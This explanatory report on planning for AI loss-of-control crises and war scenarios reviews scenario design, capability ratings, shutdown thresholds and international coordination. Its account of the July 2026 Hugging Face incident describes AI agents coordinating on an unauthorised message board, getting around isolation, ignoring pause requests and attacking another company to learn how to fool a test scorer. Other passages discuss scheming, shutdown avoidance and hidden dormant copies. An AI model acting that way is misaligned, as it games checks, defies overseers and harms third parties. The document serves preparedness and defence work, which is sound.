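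Some AI systems might fight on the human side. Governments already use AI to defend their networks, and systems with different goals, built by several developers, would have no obvious reason to join the same revolt. A government that responded to an attack by shutting down every advanced system would lose the ones defending it. Keeping them running would also be dangerous, because officials would have to work out quickly which systems to trust, and a system might help both sides in return for concessions from each.

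A war could also begin so slowly that nobody can agree on when it started, as in the invented scenario where scattered agents turn to sabotage. Schelling thought that people often fail to act until they are sure the occasion calls for it, by which time it is usually too late.

A scenario might involve no hostility at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. Any company or country that holds back from replacing people with AI risks losing to competitors that do not. The effects can also reinforce one another. For instance, firms that no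 longer employ many people could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and voters might still use their power to stop the process. But a defence ministry that planned only for an attack could watch all of this happen without having a reason to use its plans. The useful warning signs would be economic and political, such as a steep fall in human workers' share of income.

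People may not unite either. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which robotics companies build enough machines to supply and defend themselves. Employees become more loyal to these companies than to their countries, political parties take opposite sides, and governments end up fighting the companies. People direct the violence in that story, but AI systems with their own goals could exploit the same divisions.

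Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on conflict between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A government that is losing a civil war might deploy an AI system without testing it properly, or let it replace officials who have fled. The government would also have fewer people left to notice if the system was pursuing goals of its own. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work, and it depends on weaker states and armed groups getting very capable AI.

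Finally, the war might end with both sides surviving, as the invented six-week war does. An AI side could hold a group of data centres behind a ceasefire line for years, trading with some countries and blockaded by others. Planners who expect total victory for one side will not prepare for that kind of peace, in which people would have to decide whether to buy medicine from a recent enemy.

### The attack on Hugging Face

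The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a real case to compare with these stories. It was not a war, since nobody died and the agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, not acting on a quarrel with people. But it differed from most earlier scenarios in ways that matter to planners.

The attack involved many more agents than a story about one rogue machine would. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them began using a message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

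RAND's rogue agents never communicate, but OpenAI's agents organised themselves quickly, with more than 50 joining the message board within a few hours of the first message. While it was active, one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

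The agents therefore fit neither of the earlier categories, a unified AI side or a scattered one. In a war, a group like this could be organised enough to carry out a large attack but have no leader who could reliably call it off.

The agents attacked another company for a mundane reason. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

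A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the investigation, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This behavior is very different from the patient conspiracy in *AI 2027*. Anyone who tried to infer the agents' demands from their targets would also have been puzzled, because all they sought from Hugging Face was information about a test.

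OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, engineers closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem had not understood how important the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. It fits Schelling's view that surprise is partly a matter of information not reaching the people who need it.

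Attribution also happened in an unexpected order. In Robot Insurgency, players wonder whether China is responsible and learn only later that the attacker is AI. Hugging Face recognised the AI first, announcing in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the attack from beginning to end. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company did not yet know which model powered the agents. The company also said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that security researchers had already discussed.

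OpenAI's own monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Planners who ask only whether a state or an AI system was responsible will miss the questions that took longest to answer in this case, which were whose system it was and whether anyone had ordered the attack.

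The evidence about the agents' behaviour is unusually detailed but has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. The account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI because the investigators agreed not to examine how the company had responded.

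### Planning against a more capable opponent

A more basic objection to widening a set of scenarios is that AI systems, if they become better strategists than people, will think of moves that no human planner would. Anyone who could list all those moves would already be as good a strategist as the AI. A ministry might write 100 scenarios instead of ten and feel much better prepared, but still leave out the one that happens.

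A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, only that she will probably lose. But she can sometimes work out what he cannot do from the pieces he has, without predicting his moves. If he has only a king left, he cannot checkmate her, however brilliant he is, because the rules give a lone king no way to do it.

Planners can reason about AI in the same way. Computers need electricity, and software can act on the physical world only through machines or people. RAND's four requirements for human extinction rest on this kind of reasoning. Similarly, the 9/11 Commission believed that analysts who looked at a suicide hijacking from the enemy's side would soon have noticed that the plotters needed someone who could fly a large jet. The analysts could have watched for such people without guessing the date or the target.

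This answers part of the objection, but chess has fixed rules that both players know. Planners have to discover the rules of a conflict with AI and can get them wrong. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of agents got around both barriers. A scenario that treated this isolation as a fixed limit would have ruled out the attack that occurred.

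Some limits are much safer to rely on than others. A data centre without power will stop, however capable its AI is. The claim that a particular data centre has no other source of power is weaker, because an AI side could have arranged one, perhaps by paying people who did not know who they were working for. Planners should test claims like the second on real equipment and expect them to become less reliable as AI improves.

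Planners can also start from outcomes. A hospital that loses electricity needs a generator and fuel whether the cause is a storm, a foreign army or an AI system using a method nobody has thought of. Scientists similarly told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that planners should prepare for every route by which an infection can spread, rather than for one particular infection. This is harder against an intelligent opponent than against a virus, because the opponent can study the preparations. If a country could shut down its data centres only from one national control room, that room would be an obvious first target, as the fleet at Pearl Harbor was.

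Planners could also ask AI systems to suggest moves that people would miss. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has discussed a related idea he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that if people have AI systems as capable as the hostile ones, they can copy any strategy that works. He lists many ways the assumption could fail. For planning, the most serious problem is that people would need to trust the AI adviser. An adviser that shared the opponent's goals could leave the best moves off its list without anyone noticing.

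How much all this helps depends on how powerful the AI systems are. Knowing what they need could decide a war with systems of roughly human-level power, the kind Goldstein discusses. If the systems are vastly stronger, a planner may be able to predict little except defeat, and the useful scenarios would then be about the period before those systems control enough resources to fight.

### Choosing the axes first

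Planners who settle on their axes before writing any scenarios can at least see which assumptions they have varied. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives some evidence that this matters. In its trial, the government capabilities that scenarios required varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes, so choosing one typical scenario for cyberattacks and one for loss of control would have hidden much of the variation. However, the trial was small, covering only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings supporting each result.

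The five usual assumptions could serve as axes. With one alternative for each, they give 32 combinations, which would be far too many for an office like Hammond's. But six scenarios are enough to include every pair of values from any two axes.

| Do any AI systems help people? | Start | Hostility | Humans | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sudden | Open | United | Total | One system attacks every country on the same day, and only one side survives. |
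| No | Gradual | Hidden | Divided | Total | One system wins the trust of rival governments over ten years, then crushes the few that resist it. |
| No | Sudden | Hidden | Divided | Limited | One system cripples several ports overnight. Two states blame each other while it takes the servers it wanted, and then it stops. |
| Yes | Sudden | Open | Divided | Limited | AI systems join the rebels in a civil war, others help the government, and a ceasefire gives the rebels' allies a province. |
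| Yes | Gradual | Open | United | Limited | Strikes by AI agents turn into sabotage over three years. Governments contain it with their own AI systems, and both sides accept a truce. |
| Yes | Gradual | Hidden | United | Total | A group of AI systems slowly corrupts the AI guards that an alliance of governments relies on, then takes control by force. |

For example, a planner worried about hidden attacks on divided governments will find two such cases in the table. The table does not include every combination of three values, however, and it omits a sudden, hidden attack on a united world. It also does not vary anything outside the five axes, such as whether the AI systems have a leader who can negotiate. Every row assumes a war, so the table also omits the peaceful decline described by Kulveit and colleagues.

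### Premortems, rival teams and outsiders

A premortem is a quick way to find assumptions that nobody thought to vary. Before a plan takes effect, the people responsible suppose that it has failed, and each writes down why. A group planning inspections of AI training might suppose that war broke out anyway. One member could write that a friendly government secretly let the AI side use its computers, and another that the inspectors found the evidence but had nobody to report it to. Because everyone has to give a reason, a junior official can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal.

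Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested premortems on a plan for a flu epidemic. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it or listed its advantages and disadvantages. This is encouraging because planners are often overconfident, but the experiment did not show that participants had found the right weaknesses. A premortem is also limited to what its participants can imagine.

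Comparing lists from two teams that work separately can show how much each has missed and give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one team lists 12 ways a war with AI could start, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all possible ways, the total is about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16, so both missed about four.

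The estimate assumes that the teams are independent. If they have seen the same films and read the same reports, they will think of more of the same cases. With eight shared cases instead of six, the estimated total falls to 15, of which they have found 14. The set looks nearly complete because both teams overlooked the same cases.

Organisers can also choose a rival team badly. In 1976 the CIA invited a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The organisers picked people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, and the panel exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes. A team chosen for its conclusions does more to alarm or reassure planners than to widen the range of scenarios they consider. Britain first used a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan, to examine its national review of emergency capabilities in 2026,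 so there is little record yet of how well this works.

Outsiders may notice what a profession takes for granted. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says that groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way, weakened the scientific advice ministers received. According to Pulse Today, the inquiry recommended bringing in people from outside government and the civil service to challenge groupthink. But the inquiry's own evidence was that experts throughout the Western world had agreed that influenza was the greatest danger, so another university epidemiologist might have given the same advice. In planning for a war with AI, a hospital engineer or a hostage negotiator might add more than another AI researcher.

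Someone also has to listen to the people who think of wider scenarios. Before 2001, one of the most perceptive analyses of an attack by aircraft came from a trial lawyer at the Justice Department, who had become interested, apparently on his own initiative, in whether the government could legally shoot down an airliner. The 9/11 Commission found his work prescient, but the work did not lead the government to prepare.

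### Looking for missing cases

Planners can also look for what their set leaves out. They can start by writing down why they rejected each scenario, so that others can check the reasons. The aviation analysts rejected suicide hijacking because they assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate. If they had written that assumption down, other analysts could have pointed out that suicide bombers in trucks and boats had not tried to negotiate. For AI, a planner might reject a war between a government and its own cyber-defence system because the system has no reason to attack. After July 2026, a reviewer could reply that OpenAI's agents attacked a company they had no grievance against.

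Near misses are another source of scenarios. If OpenAI's staff had treated the alert of 27 June as the start of a possible scenario, they might have asked what a larger group of agents could do with the same freedom. Companies see many minor failures of this kind, and governments usually hear about them only if the companies choose to report them.

No experiment has shown that reviewing rejected scenarios or near misses prevents surprises. Both take time, and a team that investigates every odd event will have less time for serious ones. A ministry could limit the time spent by reviewing its rejected scenarios once a year and adding a new one only when it would change a decision. Britain's 2022 risk assessment took a different approach, replacing narrow disease scenarios with more generic ones. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry welcomed the change but said the government still had to ensure its scenarios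 covered a representative range of what could go wrong.

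## How are scenarios turned into contingency plans?

Officials who have read a scenario still have to decide what they would do if it happened. Suppose an advanced AI model copies itself onto rented servers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that a government can already work out who would notice this, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and which legal powers it would need.

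### From a story to instructions

In the scenario of a war with scattered agents, AI systems without owners sabotage industry in several countries, and one government wrongly blames a hostile state and bombs one of its military bases. A planner can start with the decision that did the most avoidable damage, in this case the bombing.

The planner then asks what that government needed to decide better. It needed investigators who could recognise the work of AI agents, access to hosting companies' records, and a way to compare those records with other countries' evidence. Planners call these needs "capabilities". Mengesha and colleagues describe each capability as an action and a target, such as containing (the action) an AI system that a company has already deployed (the target).

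Somebody also needs the authority to use each capability. Police may be free to exchange evidence about a crime, while sharing intelligence with a rival state may require a minister's approval. The plan should name that minister and a deputy in case nobody can reach her, and list any decisions she is not allowed to make alone.

Some parts of a contingency plan have to be in place before the crisis. A parliament might need months to pass a law that gives investigators access to hosting companies' records, and the investigators would need training. Leaders may also be busy with something else. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders rarely get to choose their priorities. For example, the attacks of September 2001 led President George W. Bush to reverse his plan to reduce America's global commitments.

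Finally, the plan needs a signpost for when to start, because officials who see one accident at a time may never realise they should act. The finished instruction could be that if investigators trace two industrial accidents within a year to servers without a human owner, the interior minister has 48 hours to ask neighbouring governments to compare records. The cabinet may not order retaliation until those governments reply or ten days pass. The ten-day limit stops an uncooperative neighbour from blocking a decision indefinitely.

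### Rating what a government could do

Even a few scenarios will produce more needs than a government can pay for. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rate each capability against each scenario on five criteria:

- Applicability: does the scenario create a need for the capability? If not, the raters leave the other criteria blank.
- Deployability: could a competent government put the capability together during the crisis, without having prepared it?
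- Necessity: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
- Effectiveness: a score from 1, for a result no better than doing nothing, to 3, for one that changes the course of the crisis.
- Side effects: a score from 1, if the action costs only money and effort, to 3, if it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger.

The raters write down their reasons before they give a score. They also fix the moment when the government would act. This is the earliest point when action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. Without this rule, one rater might imagine disconnecting a single server on the first day and another might imagine disconnecting 10,000 servers a month later.

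Planners can then use the ratings to answer different questions. Under the no-regret rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Planners count the scenarios in which it passes.

The table rates two invented capabilities in four of the invented scenarios from earlier sections. "Record comparison" lets a government compare its evidence about attacks with other countries' evidence. "Server shutdown" lets a government switch off every rented server on its territory. The four scenarios are the six-week war, the war with scattered agents, the hidden system that cripples ports while two states blame each other, and the strikes by AI agents that turn into sabotage over three years.

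| Capability | Scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record comparison | Six-week war | No | – | – | – | – | No |
| Record comparison | Scattered agents | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Record comparison | Hidden port attack | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Record comparison | Strikes and sabotage | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | Yes |
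| Server shutdown | Six-week war | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 | No |
| Server shutdown | Scattered agents | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 | No |
| Server shutdown | Hidden port attack | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |
| Server shutdown | Strikes and sabotage | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Record comparison passes in three of the four scenarios. It has no use in the six-week war, because everyone knows the attacker from the first day. Server shutdown passes only in the slowest scenario, where hospitals and banks have three years to move to other computers.

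The result depends heavily on what else the government has done. If moving hospitals and banks to protected servers now lowered the side-effects rating of a shutdown to 2 in every scenario, server shutdown would pass in all four and rank above record comparison. Raters who assumed different preparations would therefore recommend different spending.

The no-regret rule does not account for whether a measure can be deployed. Record comparison passes in three scenarios, but in two of them a government could not improvise it, so its high score is a reason to start building it early.

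The rule also covers only the harm a government does when it uses a capability, so it misses the risk of the government having that capability at all. For example, a government that could switch off every rented server might use that power against its critics when there is no crisis. Planners who want measures that do little harm if no war comes have to check for this risk separately.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar thinking to national strategy. It recommends that the United States prioritize measures that would avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep the country's long-term options open. Making the AI industry more resilient probably fits that description. The paper also proposes capabilities to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, but these would be harder to call no-regret if the rivals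 responded by arming faster.

A government that cares most about the worst outcomes can apply a different rule to the same ratings. For each capability, Mengesha and colleagues' insurance rule counts the scenarios that threaten a global catastrophe or worse and in which the capability is necessary and at least partly effective. The rule sets no limit on side effects, so if raters judged the hidden port attack severe enough, that scenario would count in favor of server shutdown despite the harm to hospitals.

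### Twelve capabilities out of thirteen

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on a small scale. They found that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, and that none of the required capabilities had a substitute. They concluded that one missing capability could make the whole response fail, and that a government with only some of the capabilities might be no better able to respond than one with none.

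If a contingency plan fails whenever any one of its capabilities fails, it may be unreliable even when each capability is fairly reliable. Suppose a plan needs 12 capabilities, each works 90 per cent of the time, and failures are independent. All 12 would work together only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). If each worked 99 per cent of the time, the figure would be 89 per cent.

But necessity is a yes-or-no rating, and real failures are often partial. A government that could not trace every copy of a hostile system might save fewer people rather than fail completely. The raters also counted a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depended on it, so one long chain of measures could account for many of the 12.

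The pilot also examined which capabilities governments could improvise. In 62 per cent of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government needed the capability but could not assemble it in time. The figure for cyberattacks was lower, at 36 per cent, because governments already have institutions that deal with cyberattacks.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use. Coordination seems to be useful in nearly all scenarios but rarely decisive. It is also cheap, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments start by choosing a lead institution for each kind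 of crisis and checking their contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allies.

These numbers are illustrative, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairings, preferably with several experts for each. The method describes the capabilities a competent government would need, so each country would still have to find out which of them it has.

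Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out triggers, so their matrix can show that a government should be able to contain a runaway system, but not when to start containing it.

### Detection, escalation, containment and recovery

Three other reports come closer to an emergency plan. The 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues looks for gaps in how governments and companies would handle a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, concentrates on what people let AI systems do in the first place. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, in which Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly present a warning system adapted from the methods of intelligence agencies.

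| | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree on a definition and criteria, improve tests and track computing resources | Test systems before deployment, then have people and AI monitor them | Watch for seven indicators |
| Escalation | Rehearse companies' procedures and consider mandatory reporting | Write emergency plans that are easy to put into action | Use warning levels from 0 to 5 |
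| Containment | Prepare fast and flexible measures, and research better ones | Limit in advance what each system can reach and do | Left to later publications |
| Recovery | Not among the main recommendations | Not among the main recommendations | Not part of the warning system |

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also doubted that current tests would give enough warning, because a model may behave differently when tested and because anyone can change an openly available model without supervision. Among other remedies, they proposed protected channels for employees of AI companies to report dangers.

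Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by how many people they harm and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes too little economic damage to count as a national event under American homeland security standards. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Contingency plans matter most for the bounded kind, since a deviation needs no national plan and no one would survive a strict loss of control to carry one out.

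Stix and colleagues mainly advise restricting three things before anything goes wrong: where people deploy an AI system, what it can access, and what it may do without approval. For example, a port operator should treat using an AI agent to schedule cranes as high-stakes, because the port is essential infrastructure. If the agent needs only the crane timetable, the operator can deny it access to email and payments, and can require a person to approve any order that stops all the cranes. The same limits would leave the agent with fewer means of fighting if it turned hostile. Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to erode these limits, as companies find it profitable to give AI systems more access.

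#### What would count as a warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish indicators, which are kinds of behaviour that could signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of such behaviour. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, attempts to avoid shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

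The warning level depends on where and how often such cases occur. At level 1, they occur only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products already in use, and at level 3, several incidents show the same pattern. The signs of level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, human controls have failed and corrections no longer work.

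Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments and in real use. Another example of deception is therefore a weak signpost. Officials would have to watch instead for cases becoming more frequent, more harmful or more closely connected.

The attack on Hugging Face five months later would have been hard to classify. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1. But they broke into another company, coordinated without permission and pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended, so an official could find three indicators and measurable harm and choose level 4. Two governments using the same scale might disagree about whether an emergency had begun, so a plan should specify in advance how to classify a test in which agents go beyond its limits.

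### When to shut things down, and when to switch them back on

A higher warning level is useful only if it changes what someone does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers response rather than detection, and proposes different measures for accidents and for hostile systems.

For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. The breakers would disconnect the systems, give people time to investigate and allow a quick restart. If a breaker fails, the systems should stay disconnected. Against a hostile AI system, he prefers steps that senior officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

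This partly answers Sarma and colleagues' warning against automatic responses to signposts. A false alarm that disconnects one data centre for ten minutes costs its owner some money, but one that blacks out a country could kill thousands. Gruetzemacher also thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns.

It's less clear who would tell an accident from an attack in the first few minutes. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could not tell the difference even a week after the first deaths, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to do it. A circuit-breaker could be a reasonable first step in either case, provided the systems don't restart automatically, since a hostile system could wait for the restart.

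#### A threshold for drastic action

Gruetzemacher sets the threshold for each level of response according to the harm that the response itself would cause. If a shutdown would cause great damage, officials should order it only when the incident's damage is roughly as great. This guards against overreaction, but it could make a government wait too long if officials counted only the damage already done.

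Officials deciding whether to cut a region's power to stop an attack should compare the harm the shutdown would cause with the future harm it would prevent. Suppose the shutdown would kill 1,000 people and would certainly stop an attack that has killed 50. Officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack will otherwise kill 20,000 more. The expected loss without the shutdown is 4,000 deaths (0.2 × 20,000), so the shutdown is the better choice, even though it would kill 20 times as many people as the attack has so far.

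In this example, a shutdown is worth ordering once the chance of the larger attack exceeds 5 per cent (1,000 ÷ 20,000). If hospital generators reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 200, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Gruetzemacher values generators, food stores and medical supplies partly because leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if the country can survive it. These supplies may also make leaders more willing to order an unnecessary shutdown.

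#### Recovery

A shutdown contains a hostile system without necessarily destroying it. Gruetzemacher warns that a system could hide dormant copies of itself, so restoring power and networks too early could undo the containment. He adds a stage between containment and recovery, which he calls threat neutralisation, in which people find and remove whatever remains of the system.

Every extra day of searching prolongs the shortages that the shutdown causes. The safest course would be to leave some networks off permanently or replace the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the disaster had come close to ending humanity. He would also judge a recovery by whether democratic government survives and people can still change course later, so a country that restored its electricity in a week under a permanent emergency government would not meet his standard.

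### Three last-resort options

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world and threatened imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that might have a global effect and that one country could use at short notice.

| Option | Feasibility | Harm to people | Conclusion |
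|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | The damage to computers is very uncertain, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions | It could destroy power supplies and provoke nuclear retaliation | Probably not viable |
| Global internet shutdown | No central switch exists, and many of the organisations that would have to cooperate are abroad | It would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services | It might slow the AI system but would not destroy it |
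| Specialised counter-AI that competes with the hostile system or hunts it down | It is still an idea, and a capable opponent might defeat it | It would do less direct damage, but people might lose control of it too | More likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative |

Each option could hurt people more than it hurts the AI system. A government that destroyed its own power grid and communications might be unable to respond if the system survived. The independence that a counter-AI needs to defeat a hostile system may also make it hard to control. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the hostile system might have to take computers by force.

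Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about the order of these measures. Vermeer suggests releasing counter-AI first and restricting the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher would first cut off the hostile system's power and networks, then use counter-AI to remove what remains, because counter-AI can't stop the system quickly enough. But counter-AI has to travel through the same networks as its target, so a complete shutdown could protect the hidden copies it is meant to find.

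Vermeer concludes that present technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. His assessment is preliminary and excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. He also assumes that America acts alone and without advance notice, which rules out measures that depend on earlier agreements. His pessimism therefore applies more to what an unprepared government could do than to all possible defences.

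### Talking to the AI side and ending the war

These plans concentrate on stopping a hostile system. Vermeer sets aside attempts to deter, coerce or persuade it, although he thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. Gruetzemacher borrows a ladder of escalating measures from nuclear strategists, who meant it partly to signal to an enemy and leave it a way out. In his version, the steps mainly keep the response proportionate and make clear who has to approve it.

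A plan for communication would name the people who may speak for the government, say what they may offer, and explain how they would check that a message came from the AI side. It would also have to protect these negotiators from manipulation, since Gruetzemacher expects a contained system to try persuasion and deception. They could work in pairs, communicate in writing, and leave every concession to officials with no direct contact with the system. This would slow the talks, which could be a serious drawback if the AI side were growing stronger by the day.

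Containment can make a ceasefire harder to carry out. In the invented six-week war, the AI side's leadership ends the fighting by ordering every copy to stop. If governments had shut down all the networks in the first week, the order could not have reached the copies, and some might have fought on after their leaders agreed to stop. Planners could therefore keep one monitored channel open or agree on another way to deliver the order.

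Planners also need to decide what would count as the end of the conflict. Under Gruetzemacher's plan, people would lift the restrictions on a hostile system only after neutralising it. That works if people win completely, but the six-week war ends with the AI side keeping a fixed number of data centres under inspection. Officials following his plan might then never lift the restrictions, which would give the AI side little reason to accept a settlement. A plan could instead set conditions for each step of a truce, such as restoring one network after inspectors have found no secret training for three months.

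The plan should also specify who ends the emergency. Nobody can prove that every dormant copy of the AI system is gone, so a government that must wait for proof could keep its special powers forever. Giving those powers an expiry date that only a legislature can extend would at least force a public decision.

### Working with rival states

An AI system that has spread across borders would be beyond the reach of any single government. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not discuss international coordination, and says that without it countries would have to violate one another's sovereignty. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercise wanted China's help against rogue AI but could not rule out that China was the attacker. Some measures would also look like an attack to anyone not told about them beforehand. Vermeer warns that other nuclear powers would probably see an electromagnetic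 pulse as the start of a nuclear war.

The think tank Chatham House (2026) argues that a crisis could create a brief chance to cooperate. The Chernobyl nuclear accident led to international safety norms, the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks, and the WannaCry attacks of 2017 led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities. If this pattern holds for AI, diplomats could draft an agreement now so that it is ready if leaders suddenly want one after a crisis.

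Those examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and a crisis can just as easily leave governments blaming each other. COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020, but World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Cooperation after a disaster also comes too late for the people it could have saved.

Governments could agree in advance on notification alone. Each would promise to warn the others before shutting down international networks or entering a data centre that foreign companies use, and would name an official who can be reached by telephone at any hour. Rivals could accept this without much trust in each other. The agreement would not settle harder questions, such as whether one country may destroy a hostile AI system on another's territory.

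### How detailed should a plan be?

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends making crisis plans as detailed as America's Cold War nuclear plan. Such detail matters most in the first hours of a crisis. An official who has to find out which company runs a data centre, who holds the keys and which hospitals depend on it will lose time that the AI side can use.

The nuclear plan also shows the danger of giving leaders too few choices. Fred Kaplan recounts in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that General David Shoup of the Marine Corps asked whether the first version allowed the United States not to attack China if China was not in the war. General Thomas Power, whose bombers would carry out the plan, said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would spoil the plan. The Kennedy administration later revised it to give the president more choices.

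A plan for war with AI could go wrong in the same way. If it ordered the army to attack every copy of a certain model, the army might destroy copies that were defending a power grid for the human side. Planners can reduce this danger by writing detailed instructions for separate actions, such as isolating a data centre, warning hospitals or opening talks, and letting leaders choose among them. Exercises would then have to test combinations of these actions, because one may undo another. For example, shutting down a network could cut off the talks.

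Detailed plans also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues cite America's national planning scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s and still shaped official lists of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They recommend reviewing scenarios and ratings whenever events reach agreed signposts. For AI, one signpost could be the first system that can run for a month without human maintenance, since any plan that relies on cutting the system off from its engineers would then need rewriting.

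### What governments have adopted

Governments have begun to include AI in their emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The paper describes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be true, but listing a danger does not determine who would order a shutdown or negotiate with an AI system.

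The Cabinet Office's 2026 review of Britain's emergency capabilities, supported by the Government Office for Science, could lead to such a plan. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the government has not made anyone responsible for working out which capabilities departments would need in an AI crisis. The national risk assessment is a poor substitute because it excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

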